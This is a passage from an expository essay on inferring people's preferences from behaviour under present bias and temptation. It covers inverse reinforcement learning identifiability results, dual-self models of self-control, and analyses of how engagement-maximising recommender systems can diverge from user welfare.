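In the most relevant example for welfare, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the long way round to the café. The program gives a probability of 59 per cent that they prefer the café, even though they ate there less often, because the detour would be odd for someone who wasn't avoiding temptation. A version without time inconsistency infers that they prefer doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

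Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements in three experiments.

1. They told 120 people that the traveller knew which restaurants were open, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.
2. They gave another 71 people no such background and asked them to explain one of the two routes in their own words. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were then more common explanations than temptation. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route.
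3. They showed 50 people the three meals, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

The first experiment gives the clearest evidence that people allow for temptation when they judge what someone wants, although the earlier trips had already suggested the answer. The third only weakly supports the claim that people consider more than the number of visits. All three measure whether the program agrees with human observers. They don't test whether either is right about the traveller, who was fictional. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement.

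The program can infer the bias and the preference together only because it considers a small set of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, including one that works against the agent's own preferences. Evans and colleagues exclude such planners. Their normative assumption is that Alice wants something, has roughly accurate or understandably mistaken beliefs, and departs from good planning only through noise and hyperbolic discounting.

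### When the observer knows the discount function

Skalse and Abate ask what an observer could learn about the reward from unlimited behaviour if the observer knew exactly how the person discounts and whether they are naive or sophisticated. They consider problems with finitely many states and actions that must end within a fixed number of steps. The limit on steps matters because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so an endless series of evenings might have no finite value. A month of evenings would satisfy these conditions if each day had its own states.

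For a naive chooser, the value of an action is

Qᴺ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + max V¹(s′)]

where V¹(s′) is the value of a plan that starts in the next state, with its first reward weighted by d(1), its second by d(2) and so on. The maximum is over all possible plans. For a sophisticated chooser, Skalse and Abate replace the best-looking plan with what the person will actually do. Putting these values into the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each action. At the gym, buying a membership has a value of 1 for the naive chooser and −1 for the sophisticated one. With a noise scale of 1, the naive chooser therefore buys 73 per cent of the time and the sophisticated one 27 per cent. (This sophisticated chooser foresees their own bias but not their random errors.)

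In sophisticated choice, unlike ordinary planning, the value of reaching a tie can depend on how the person will break it. Someone with a k of 1 is indifferent between 1 now and 2 a step later, but a step earlier they valued these at 1/2 and 2/3. Skalse and Abate assume that the person chooses each tied option equally often, which makes the Q-values unique.

A resolute chooser may act differently in the same state depending on when they made their plan. Offered a reward of 2 now or 3 a step later, someone who starts planning at that moment takes the 2, because the delayed 3 counts as only 1.5. Someone who made their plan two steps earlier waits for the 3, because when they planned, the 2 counted as 2/3 and the 3 as 3/4.

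Skalse and Abate's exact result extends potential shaping to these choosers. Under the naive or the sophisticated model, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in every state, their Q-values differ by the same amount for all actions. The amount can vary between states, and Skalse and Abate prove that for any choice of amounts there is a reward function that produces them. They construct it by starting with the states in which every action ends the problem and working backwards, setting each earlier reward to give the required Q-value.

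Unlike ordinary potential shaping, this has no simple formula, and rewards that match in one environment may not match in another. Skalse and Abate did not find a corresponding result for resolute choosers, whose Q-values change over time even though their rewards do not.

### Why the best policy stays hidden

This ambiguity can make it impossible to tell what would be best for the person. Suppose the observer knows that b is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. A log of work nights then shows only that

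w − 0.45c = 1

The person might get 1 from the video and not mind being tired, or get 10 from the video and lose 20 from a tired morning. Substituting w = 1 + 0.45c into the long-run value, w − 0.9c, gives 1 − 0.45c. A late night is therefore good for the person in the long run if they lose less than about 2.2 from a tired morning, and bad if they lose more. So even with exactly the right model of the bias, the observer doesn't know whether to recommend going to bed.

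Skalse and Abate generalise this to every environment in which at least one choice affects the probability of reaching some state other than the end, which includes nearly all environments. Their proof constructs a second reward function that explains the behaviour equally well.

1. Find a state that some choice makes more or less likely, and that the person cannot reach from any other such state.
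2. Add x to the reward for every step into that state.
3. Subtract x/d(1) from the reward for every step out of it.

When the person decides whether to enter the state (a tired morning, in the evening example), the added rewards come to x − d(1) × x/d(1) = 0, so their behaviour stays the same. But someone who applies exponential discounting to the new rewards gets x − γx/d(1), which is not zero unless γ equals d(1). If γ differs, a sufficiently large positive or negative x will change which policy is best.

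For a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1, this argument applies to every exponential rate except a γ of 0.5. A second theorem covers that case. If two discount functions differ at any step that the problem is long enough to reach, the same ambiguity arises in some environment. Skalse and Abate construct one where the person either stops at once or sets off on a fixed sequence of steps. Adding x to the reward for stopping and x/d(t) to the reward at step t leaves the person's choice unchanged, but changes the comparison for anyone who gives step t a different weight. At step 2 the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4, so the ambiguity arises in some environment even with a γ of 0.5.

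Skalse and Abate state both theorems for naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers, but they prove the first only for naive ones and say the other proofs are analogous. The argument carries over to sophisticated choosers, who also reweight rewards at each step, but it is less secure for resolute ones. If a resolute person with a k of 1 made their plan one step before the choice, the two changes are worth x/2 and −2x/3, which do not cancel. Resolute choosers' behaviour can reveal more because they carry out plans made in advance, much like someone who makes a binding choice at breakfast.

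The ambiguity in the theorems is not specific to present bias. It also arises between two exponential rates, as when an observer judges someone with a γ of 0.9 by a γ of 0.91. For an exponential discounter, the observer can avoid it by using the person's own discount factor, because all the candidate rewards then agree. But a present-biased person's own weights favour bed when applied at breakfast and the video when applied at eleven. An observer who wants a single consistent verdict therefore has to choose weights that differ from the ones behind the behaviour, and the candidate rewards may then disagree.

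The theorems also assume that the observer sees one environment and allows any reward function. An observer who knows b and γ can add free mornings to the log, infer that w is 10 and bγc is 9, and conclude that c is 20. As with exponential discounting, this inference works only if the pleasure of watching doesn't depend on what follows.

A phone lock doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because it adds a new state, an evening with a locked phone, and the proof applies to that state too. The person might enjoy locking the phone at breakfast and dislike the locked evening just enough to cancel out that enjoyment. Most observers would dismiss this possibility based on their own view of what people enjoy rather than on the person's behaviour.

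### Estimating present bias from real decisions

Economists have met the same difficulty in data on real decisions. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2010) studied why many women do not have mammograms. They extended dynamic discrete choice to include γ, the present-bias factor b, and the present-bias factor that a woman expects to have in future. She is sophisticated if the expected factor equals b and fully naive if it is 1. A naive woman may keep putting off an appointment because she believes she will go next time. Fang and Wang reported evidence of both present bias and naivety.

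A woman might also skip mammograms because she dislikes them, so Fang and Wang needed a way to separate bias from taste. They used *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that some variable affects what happens later but not how rewarding an action is now. In the late-night example, one such variable is whether tomorrow is a working day, provided that videos are equally enjoyable every evening. In the version they published in 2015, Fang and Wang claimed that with enough of these restrictions, almost every data set the model could generate would determine all the parameters.

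Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the proof does not support this claim. Fang and Wang applied a theorem about systems with more equations than unknowns. Under its conditions, almost all conceivable data sets fit no parameter values. The data sets that the model can generate are all among the rare exceptions that "almost every data set" leaves out, and the theorem implies nothing about them.

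Abbring and Daljord give an example with two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and three measurements that each equal a₁ + a₂. The model has more equations than unknowns and passes Fang and Wang's test, but no data can separate a₁ from a₂. The work-night log has the same problem, because each additional work night only measures w − bγc again.

This criticism invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the mammography estimates are wrong. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, think Fang and Wang's model may be identifiable after all. They prove that without restrictions, any choice of b and γ fits the data with exactly one set of rewards. They also show that two exclusion restrictions usually narrow b and γ to a finite number of pairs. Each restriction gives a polynomial equation in b and γ, and the maximum number of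 solutions depends on the number of periods or states.

Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-period problem in which two restrictions determine b and γ exactly, but found that a realistic amount of data gives a good estimate only of the product bγ and poor estimates of b and γ separately. The product sets how much the person values the whole future relative to the present. The present-bias factor has a separate effect, usually a small one, only because a sophisticated person disagrees with what they will choose later and takes this into account now. Abbring and colleagues also describe an application to margarine purchases, but the version of the paper posted in 2025 omits the estimates. Daljord, who had computed them, died in 2020, and his co-authors no longer have access to the data.

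The method also sets the reward for one action to zero in every state. Abbring and colleagues acknowledge that this step, though standard, is a substantive assumption that choice data cannot test. The assumption would be a serious problem in the late-nights example, because getting up is the only action available in the morning. Its reward would be zero whether the person was tired or rested, so the model would leave out the harm of a tired morning.

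Abbring and colleagues' method works only if people correctly foresee their own bias, so it cannot test Fang and Wang's finding of naivety. Abbring and colleagues report that Mahajan and colleagues identified partial naivety in a three-period model of demand for insecticide-treated bed nets, using a particular set of restrictions.

Abbring and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the exclusion restrictions, which vary the future consequences of a choice but do not capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias. They suggest looking for people who restrict their own future options for no immediate reward, for instance by locking up savings. As of 2020, they knew of nobody who had formally used such behaviour to identify a dynamic discrete choice model.

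## Impulse as a second reward

People locked up their savings long before anyone proposed using such behaviour to estimate present bias. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) gives the example of Christmas clubs, savings accounts that customers were expected to leave alone until December. For many years these accounts paid no interest, so an ordinary savings account looked like a better deal. People joined anyway, even though in standard consumer theory nobody gains by giving up options.

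A sophisticated person with present bias does have a reason to join, because they foresee that they would otherwise spend the money. Shefrin and Thaler thought this explanation left out the conflict a person can have within a single moment. A present-biased person changes their mind between breakfast and eleven at night, but at any one moment they have a single ranking of their options. Someone who hesitates over the next video, knowing they should be in bed, is in conflict at that moment. We can describe this conflict by giving the person two reward functions.

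### The planner and the doers

Shefrin and Thaler model a person who spends a lifetime's income over several periods. In each period, spending is controlled by a *doer* whose utility depends only on what the person spends in that period. The person also has a *planner*, whose utility depends on the utilities of all the doers. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend it immediately.

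The planner has two ways to prevent this. A rule, such as a ban on borrowing, limits what the doer can spend. It leaves the pleasure of spending intact but works badly in unexpected circumstances. Guilt reduces the doer's pleasure from spending until the doer stops short of the limit. This is flexible, but it also spoils some of the spending that the planner would have allowed.

Shefrin and Thaler use self-imposed rules to explain why many students turn down subsidised loans at 3 per cent interest. Even a very patient student could profit by putting the money in a savings account, so patience can't explain the refusals. An observer who ignored such rules might conclude that these students dislike having money. The final version of the theory appeared in 1981, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed it among Thaler's main contributions when he won the economics prize.

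### Temptation that costs something even when people resist

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, asked what behaviour would reveal a second reward. In their model, a person chooses a menu in the morning and picks an option from it later. Each option x has a value u(x), which is what it is worth to the person when nothing else is available, and a temptation v(x). The value of a menu A is

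U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maxima run over the options in A. When the time comes, the person picks the option with the highest u + v. The menu is then worth the u of that option, minus a cost of self-control, which is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one they picked.

Suppose that going to bed has a u and a v of 0, and that watching another video has a u of −2.

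| | Mild temptation: v(watch) = 1.5 | Strong temptation: v(watch) = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| u + v for watching | −0.5 | 1 |
| What the person does at eleven | Goes to bed | Watches |
| Value of an evening with the phone | −1.5 | −2 |
| Value of an evening without it | 0 | 0 |

The mildly tempted person goes to bed either way, but would give up as much as 1.5 to lock the phone away, because resisting it is unpleasant. A sophisticated person with present bias would give up nothing to remove an option they were certain to turn down. An observer can therefore distinguish the two models by looking for people who give something up to avoid temptations they would have resisted.

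Strongly tempted people don't provide this evidence. The lock is worth 2 to them because it prevents a late night, which present bias can also explain. Gul and Pesendorfer note that when nobody can resist temptation, their model predicts the same behaviour as Robert Strotz's 1955 theory of people whose preferences change over time. Random mistakes also make the test harder to interpret, because a present-biased person who gives in on one evening in twenty would pay a little for a lock. The observer therefore has to find people who pay more than avoiding that risk is worth.

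Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's preferences between all possible menus, including menus of lotteries, determine both u and v, apart from their zero points and a shared unit. This requires that the person sometimes resists temptation, and that u and v neither agree completely nor rank everything in opposite orders. If the person never resists, u and v have separate units, so the observer can't compare their sizes.

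The log of late nights contains no choices between menus. The person's behaviour at eleven depends only on u + v. Under the same Boltzmann rule, 73 late nights in 100 therefore imply only that this sum is higher by 1 for watching than for going to bed. Watching might be worth 1 to the person, with no temptation, or −8, with a temptation of 9.

The proof also relies on the *set betweenness* axiom. Under this axiom, if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, a later paper, argues that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention temptations that add up. If a phone with both a game and a video app is harder to put down than a phone with only one of them, the combined menu can be worse than either menu alone.

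### Two selves with the same tastes

*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) presents a model of self-control that also accounts for preference reversals. The model has a long-run self and a series of short-run selves. They get the same satisfaction from the present, but only the long-run self takes the future into account. The long-run self can change what the short-run self chooses, but doing so reduces the satisfaction of both. In the simplest version, this reduction, called the control cost, is proportional to the immediate satisfaction that the person forgoes. Fudenberg and Levine show that the model is equivalent to one person solving a single decision problem that includes the control cost.

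Suppose someone can have 1 unit of pleasure next month or 2 units the month after. Neither option offers pleasure now, so they have no impulse to resist and wait for the 2 units. If they can instead have 1 unit now or 2 next month, waiting means resisting the immediate unit. Ignoring discounting, they take the 1 unit now if resisting each immediate unit counts for more than 1 unit against waiting.

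The same model fits the late nights. Let m be the cost of forgoing one unit of immediate pleasure. Watching is worth w − γc, as before, and going to bed is now worth −mw, because the person has to resist a video worth w. The difference is

(1 + m)w − γc = (1 + m) × [w − γc/(1 + m)]

The expression in square brackets is the formula for a person with a present-bias factor b of 1/(1 + m). When m is 1, b is 0.5, and the factor of 1 + m in front does not change behaviour if the noise scale is twice as large. Fudenberg and Levine find a similar equivalence in a model of how people spend unexpected cash.

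The present-biased person gets 10 from the video and loses 20 from a tired morning. A second person, with control costs, the same w and c, an m of 1 and a noise scale of 2, would behave identically on work nights, before free mornings, when the tiredness comes a step later, and when making a binding choice at breakfast. A late night is worth −8 to both, but an early night is worth 0 to the present-biased person and −10 to the second person, who has to resist the video. An assistant that persuaded the second person to go to bed early would make them worse off by 2, while one that removed the video before they had to resist it would make them better off by 8. To tell the two people apart, the observer would have to find out what a lock is worth to each of them on evenings when they would have gone to bed anyway.

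Fudenberg and Levine also draw on an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, who asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those memorising seven digits, 63 per cent chose cake, compared with 41 per cent of those memorising two. When people saw only photographs of the desserts, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results suggest that self-control competes with other mental work. They don't establish that there are two selves, because the present-bias factor could also fall when people are busy, as Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge.

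They take the experiment as a reason to think that each extra unit of self-control is harder than the last. If so, an option that the person never takes can change their choice between the others. Suppose that broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream have long-run values of 10, 8 and 0 and immediate pleasures of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose also that self-control lowers an option's value by the square of the pleasure forgone, compared with the most tempting option on the menu. Without ice cream, broccoli is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and beats yogurt at 8. With ice cream on offer, broccoli is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and yogurt 8 − 1 = 7, so the person switches to yogurt. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of choosing broccoli over yogurt never depend on a third option, so an observer using that rule would infer different rewards from the two menus, although the person's tastes are the same.

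Fudenberg and Levine later corrected a weakness in their model. In *Timing and Self-Control* (2012), they showed that if the short-run self cares only about the current period, the model's predictions are too sensitive to the timing of decisions, and even to extra periods when no one can act. The problem disappears if the short-run self gives some weight to the future.

### A doughnut or a kale smoothie

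Peysakhovich extended these ideas to any Markov decision process. In his model, the impulsive system (system 1) and the reflective system (system 2) can have different rewards as well as different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. His example is a dieter choosing a snack.

| | Doughnut | Kale smoothie |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 reward | 1 | 0 |
| System 2 reward | −1 | 1 |
| Value if eaten now | −1 | 1 − ψ |
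| Value if ordered for tomorrow | −γ₂ | γ₂ − ψγ₁ |

The bottom two rows give the system 2 reward minus a *cognitive control cost*. This cost is ψ times the system 1 reward that the person gives up by not taking the doughnut, the option with the highest system 1 reward. The person takes the option with the higher value, so they choose kale now if 1 − ψ ≥ −1, that is, if ψ ≤ 2. They order kale for tomorrow if ψ ≤ 2γ₂/γ₁.

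If γ₂ is 0.99 and γ₁ is 0.6, the second limit is 3.3. A person with a ψ of 3 eats the doughnut today, because the doughnut is worth −1 and the kale −2, but orders kale for tomorrow, because it is worth −0.81 and the doughnut −0.99. The choice reverses because system 1 discounts tomorrow's doughnut more steeply than system 2 discounts the damage to the diet.

The control cost also affects how much someone would pay to have kale available tomorrow as well as a doughnut. If ψ is above 2, they would pay nothing, because they would eat the doughnut anyway. If ψ is 1, they would choose the kale, but having to resist the doughnut would reduce the benefit of that choice from 2 to 1.

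In a longer sequence of choices, the control cost depends on what system 1 predicts. Peysakhovich considers two versions. In the *naive* version, system 1 predicts that it will get its way from the next step onwards, so the reward for each action, after the control cost, is

r₂(s, a) − ψ [V₁(s) − Q₁(s, a)]

where V₁ and Q₁ are the values that system 1 would obtain by following its own best plan. In the *sophisticated* version, system 1 correctly predicts the person's later choices, and the person acts to maximise V₂ + ψV₁, the sum of the two systems' values with system 1 weighted by ψ.

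Suppose the person has to pass two doors to reach a doughnut and would turn back at the second. Turning back at the first door has no control cost under the sophisticated version, because the person was never going to reach the doughnut, but it does have one under the naive version, because system 1 still predicts a doughnut.

### What ordinary IRL concludes about doughnuts

Peysakhovich tested the inference in 2018 on simulated agents that walked around a grid containing a doughnut and a kale smoothie. Reaching either one ended the walk. The discount factors were 0.99 and 0.6, and ψ was 5. From a corner of the grid, both the sophisticated and the naive agent went around the doughnut to reach the kale. The sophisticated agent passed one step away from the doughnut, while the naive agent stayed much further away. Agents that started close to the doughnut ate it.

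For each kind of agent, he generated 50 slightly random walks from every possible starting square. He repeated the experiment 16 times, giving every inference method the true discount factors so that any failure would come from the behaviour model. Searches that improved a guess step by step got stuck on very poor answers, so he had to find the best-fitting rewards with a method that compares many guesses at once.

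| Behaviour model used for the inference | Walks by naive agents | Walks by sophisticated agents |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, rational choice | Wrong: the agent likes doughnuts | Wrong: the agent likes doughnuts |
| Two systems, naive | Right: only system 1 likes doughnuts | Wrong |
| Two systems, sophisticated | Right order of preferences | Right: only system 1 likes doughnuts |

Ordinary IRL fails because some agents eat the doughnut when there is kale further away, and a single reward can explain this only if the doughnut's reward is positive. An assistant relying on that inference would give the person a doughnut rather than nothing, which would reduce their system 2 reward by 1. When applied to sophisticated agents, the naive two-system model was as misleading as ordinary IRL.

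The agents followed Peysakhovich's model exactly, so the experiment shows what goes wrong if people choose this way, but not whether they do. He regarded the choice between the naive and sophisticated versions as an open empirical question. Later researchers have applied two-reward models to online platforms. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used one to explain why people find these platforms hard to leave. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) combines choices with ratings to estimate how enriching and how tempting each item is.

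### Two rewards to identify

The discount factors that Peysakhovich supplied do much of the work. Under the sophisticated version, if the person makes a binding choice n steps ahead, the doughnut's advantage over the kale is

γ₂ⁿA + γ₁ⁿB

where A is the difference between their system 2 rewards and B is ψ times the difference between their system 1 rewards. In the experiment A was −2 and B was 5, so the advantage would be 3 for an immediate choice and 1.02 for a choice one step ahead. An observer who can measure both and knows the discount factors has two equations and can solve them for A and B.

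If the observer wrongly believes that γ₁ is 0.3, the same two measurements give an A of 0.17 and a B of 2.83, and the observer would conclude that even the reflective system slightly prefers doughnuts. Choices made further ahead can expose this mistake. Two steps ahead, the observer would expect the doughnut to be better by 0.42, but the person finds it worse by 0.16. With measurements at enough different delays, the observer could estimate both discount factors along with A and B. They still couldn't separate ψ from the size of system 1's rewards, because only their product affects behaviour.

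Peysakhovich also restricted the rewards to the doughnut and the kale. Without that restriction, an observer couldn't even tell from walks on a single grid that there were two systems, because by Cao and colleagues' formula a single reward function would fit the walks too. Someone who goes around the doughnut might just like the squares along the detour. The second reward explains the detour better only if the observer already has reason to think that people don't care which squares they walk on.

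Even if the observer could measure A and B perfectly, they would know only that a patient component of the person's choices favours kale and an impatient one favours the doughnut. According to Peysakhovich, an advantage of a two-system model over present-bias models is that it can be used to tell unambiguously whether an intervention helps, provided system 2's utility is the person's true utility. That condition is an assumption of his model, and the person's choices can't test it.

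Shefrin and Thaler explain why favouring a person's earlier preference over a later one needs a separate justification. A man shopping for dinner at three in the afternoon prefers fish, but he knows that by dinner time he will prefer meat. Buying fish makes sense only if his afternoon preference is in some way the right one, and nothing in the example suggests that it is. They contrast him with someone who always orders too much in restaurants because they are hungry and can smell the food. That person recognises the error, so phoning in the order at three is sensible.

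Fudenberg and Levine consider the long-run self's utility the obvious standard of welfare in their model, because both selves enjoy the same things and the long-run self also counts the future. They say the standard is less obvious when the two selves disagree about the present. In Peysakhovich's example, the two systems disagree, since eating the doughnut is worth 1 to one and −1 to the other.

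## When more engagement means less welfare

Picking a doughnut or a kale smoothie is a single choice, but using a video app involves a long run of small ones, and the company behind the app records how long the run lasts. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the company to a well-meaning party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps, assumes the guest wants more, and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Their model likewise considers a company that wants only to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement, defined as the number of items a user gets through in one session.

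### A session in two phases

The user has an impulsive and a reflective system, as in the dual-self models, and watches one video after another. We can describe the session with four numbers.

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective system while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in that time, such as sleep.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective system still wants another. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the *span* of the content.
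- p is the probability that a video appeals to the impulsive system, in which case the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call it *moreishness*.

Suppose the person has opened the app. The first phase of the session lasts as long as the reflective system would choose to continue. The person watches one video for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q² and so on, so the average number of videos is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each is worth v − W more than the alternative. The impulsive system makes no difference in this phase, because when a video doesn't appeal to it, the reflective system takes over and chooses to continue anyway.

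The second phase begins when the reflective system has had enough. With probability p the last video appealed to the impulsive system, and the person watches one more. With probability p² they watch at least two more, and so on, which adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) videos. The reflective system gets nothing from these, and each one costs W. Adding the two phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

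net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues use the same formulas, except that they set both quantities to zero when a person foresees a negative net utility, because that person doesn't open the app.

Now let v be 1.5 and W be 1, and suppose for the moment that the person opens the app regardless.

| | q | p | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
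| More moreish videos | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |
| Videos with a longer span | 0.95 | 0.5 | 21 | 9 |

Either change nearly doubles the length of a session. Making the videos more moreish adds eight videos that the person didn't want, while lengthening the span adds ten that they wanted.

The company couldn't tell from a complete record of session lengths which change it had made. A session's length depends on the sum of two independent waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping q and p doesn't change the distribution of session lengths. For example, someone with a q of 0.9 and a p of 0.5 and someone with a q of 0.5 and a p of 0.9 both average 11 videos per session, but the first person wants 10 of them and the second wants 2. With unlimited data, an observer could work out the two values but not which one described the impulse.

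Repeated visits do give some information about a person's welfare. If the person who wants 2 videos out of 11 foresees watching the other 9, they will open the app only if the 2 they want are worth at least 5.5 each. But this inference assumes that they have that foresight, which we can't infer from session lengths either.

### Why users quit abruptly

Suppose the company keeps q at 0.9 and v at 1.5 and gradually makes its videos more moreish. As p rises from zero, sessions lengthen from 10 videos and net utility falls from 5. When p reaches 5/6, sessions average 15 videos and net utility is zero. If p rises any further, net utility becomes negative, so a user who foresees this stops opening the app and engagement drops from 15 videos to zero.

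Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes. The level that maximises engagement is

p = 1 − W / [(v − W)/(1 − q) + W]

and at that level the user gains nothing from the app. The company sees engagement improve with every adjustment until the user goes "cold turkey".

In this model, a wary user doesn't benefit from cutting down, for example by planning to stop after three videos. Every video comes from the same distribution, so whenever the reflective system is in control and still wants more, its prospects are the same as they were at the start, and continuing is worthwhile if opening the app was.

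Across many users, the change can look like success if a company measures only average session length. Suppose that half of the users have a W of 1 and the other half, with less to do in the evening, have a W of 0.75. When p is 0.5, both groups average 11 videos. When p rises to 0.9, those with a W of 1 leave. The others stay and average 19 videos, although their net utility falls from 6.75 to 0.75. Average session length rises by 73 per cent, but total viewing falls by 14 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that companies look at how many people use a platform, and how often, as well as how long each session lasts.

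### The content manifold

A company can't set p, q and v directly. It chooses features it can observe, such as the topic of a video, and each choice results in some combination of the three numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the *content manifold*. A company that tests features and keeps whatever lengthens sessions moves from one combination to another without knowing how each number is changing.

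If p is zero and the company finds videos with both a higher value and a longer span, engagement and utility rise together. If more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, engagement is a good guide to utility only up to a point. For example, if v is 1.5 + 0.4p and q is still 0.9, net utility rises from 5 at a p of zero to a maximum of 6 at a p of 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions average 18.6 videos. Compared with that maximum, this user would lose 1 unit of utility if moreish videos were banned and all 6 if the company maximised engagement.

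Companies can also change a feed's p, q and v by mixing items from several sources. If each item's source is chosen at random, the feed's p, q and v are the weighted averages of the sources' values. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to analyse reminders to take a break, which they treat as items with low value, low moreishness and a long span. Suppose one item in ten is a break that takes as long as a video, has no value, never appeals to the impulsive system and leaves the person's appetite unchanged. If the videos have a p of 0.8, the breaks raise net utility from 1 to 1.3. If the videos have a p of 0.5, the breaks lower it from 4 to 3.1, because they mostly interrupt people who are glad to be watching.

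Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content on a manifold isn't the best for the user, it is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. This is because, if it is no more moreish, the extra viewing must come from videos that the user wants. If a larger number of wanted videos adds up to less utility, each must be worth less.

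Content with a longer span and a lower value can leave users worse off even if they have no impulses. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. When p is zero, users watch only the videos they want to watch. Videos with a value of 1.5 and a q of 0.9 then give sessions of 10 videos and a net utility of 5, while videos with a value of 1.2 and a q of 0.95 give sessions of 20 videos and a net utility of 4.

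A companion theorem gives conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless. If p never exceeds α, and every v on the manifold lies within β of some value v₀, the user loses at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Suppose that v₀ is 1.5, α is 0.1 and the best content gives sessions of 10 videos, with a net utility of about 5. The user loses at most 0.37 if β is 0.01, but at most 2.2 if β is 0.1, because small shortfalls add up over a session. The company can't tell from session lengths whether its content meets these conditions, because they concern p and v.

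The number of recommendations raises a similar problem. A longer list probably contains something better, but every thumbnail is another chance to trigger the user's impulsive system. If each has a 10 per cent chance, a list of five triggers it 41 per cent of the time. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce lists that are too long, though not always. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of a user who wants exactly one video. This user is better off with two options than with one but watches less, because having a choice makes them fussier and they leave if both options are mediocre.

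The content available to a platform can also change as creators respond to what the platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement by investing in quality and in tricks such as clickbait. The model predicts that content with more of one tends to have more of the other, and a Twitter dataset shows the same correlation. In some cases, the model also predicts that recommending content by engagement leaves users worse off than recommending it at random.

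### What the results depend on

All-or-nothing quitting depends on assuming that every video comes from the same distribution and that the user's appetite ends at a random moment. Kleinberg and colleagues also work out a version in which each video is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Suppose the first video is worth 3, each later one is worth 10 per cent less than the one before, and W is 1. With a p of zero, the user watches 11 videos and gains 9.6. With a p of 0.9, the user decides to leave at the first opportunity after the fifth video, but still watches 14 on average and gains only 6.7. As p rises, sessions get longer, except for a drop each time the user decides to leave one video sooner. Engagement can still rise while utility falls, but the company gets some warning before the user quits for good.

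The model also covers only a single session, so it leaves out any effect of a late night on the next session. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) models behaviour over many visits, using equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Frequent use depletes the user's interest, and low interest reduces use. A break lets interest recover, so well-timed breaks can increase engagement in the long run. A company that maximised long-run engagement would therefore have a reason to let people rest. But Saig and Rosenfeld count interactions instead of measuring welfare, and they tested their method on simulated users built from real data.

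People also need foresight to quit. Someone who believes that p is 0.5 when it is 0.9 opens the app every evening expecting to gain 4, but loses 4. Their engagement stays high, so the company never gets the signal that a user with a more accurate estimate of p would send by leaving.

A far-sighted user may also have a better option than quitting. In Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, the reflective system decides whether to accept each recommendation, and the impulsive system decides only how long the person then spends on it. By refusing tempting items, users can teach the algorithm to recommend better ones, but they give up whatever the tempting items were worth. If other users' behaviour strongly favours the tempting items, refusing pays only for someone who looks ahead over more than

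r_b / (r_b − r_a)

interactions, where r_b is the reward for the better item and r_a the reward for the tempting one. With rewards of 1 and 0.8, that is 5 interactions. Anyone more short-sighted accepts the tempting items and keeps getting them. Shirali shows that a button for signalling disinterest can help, even if pressing it takes effort. If the tempting item holds people's attention for twice as long and pressing the button costs 0.1, the required horizon falls to 3.5.

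Such strategies make behaviour harder to interpret. The far-sighted user refuses an item worth 0.8 to them, and an observer who treats the refusal as an ordinary choice will conclude that the user dislikes it.

The conclusion about welfare depends on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective system's preferences are the person's actual ones, which gives videos in the second phase no value. If each of those videos is instead worth x to the person, the session of 19 moreish videos has a net utility of 5 − 9(1 − x), which is positive if x is above 0.44. If x is above 1, the person is better off the longer the impulse lasts. Changing x doesn't change session lengths if the person's decisions about opening and closing the app stay the same, so records of those lengths can't show which value of x is right.

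### A gap without any impulse

Users can spend longer on an app and get less out of it even if the app isn't exploiting their impulses. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a large gap between engagement and utility among users who always choose what is best for them.

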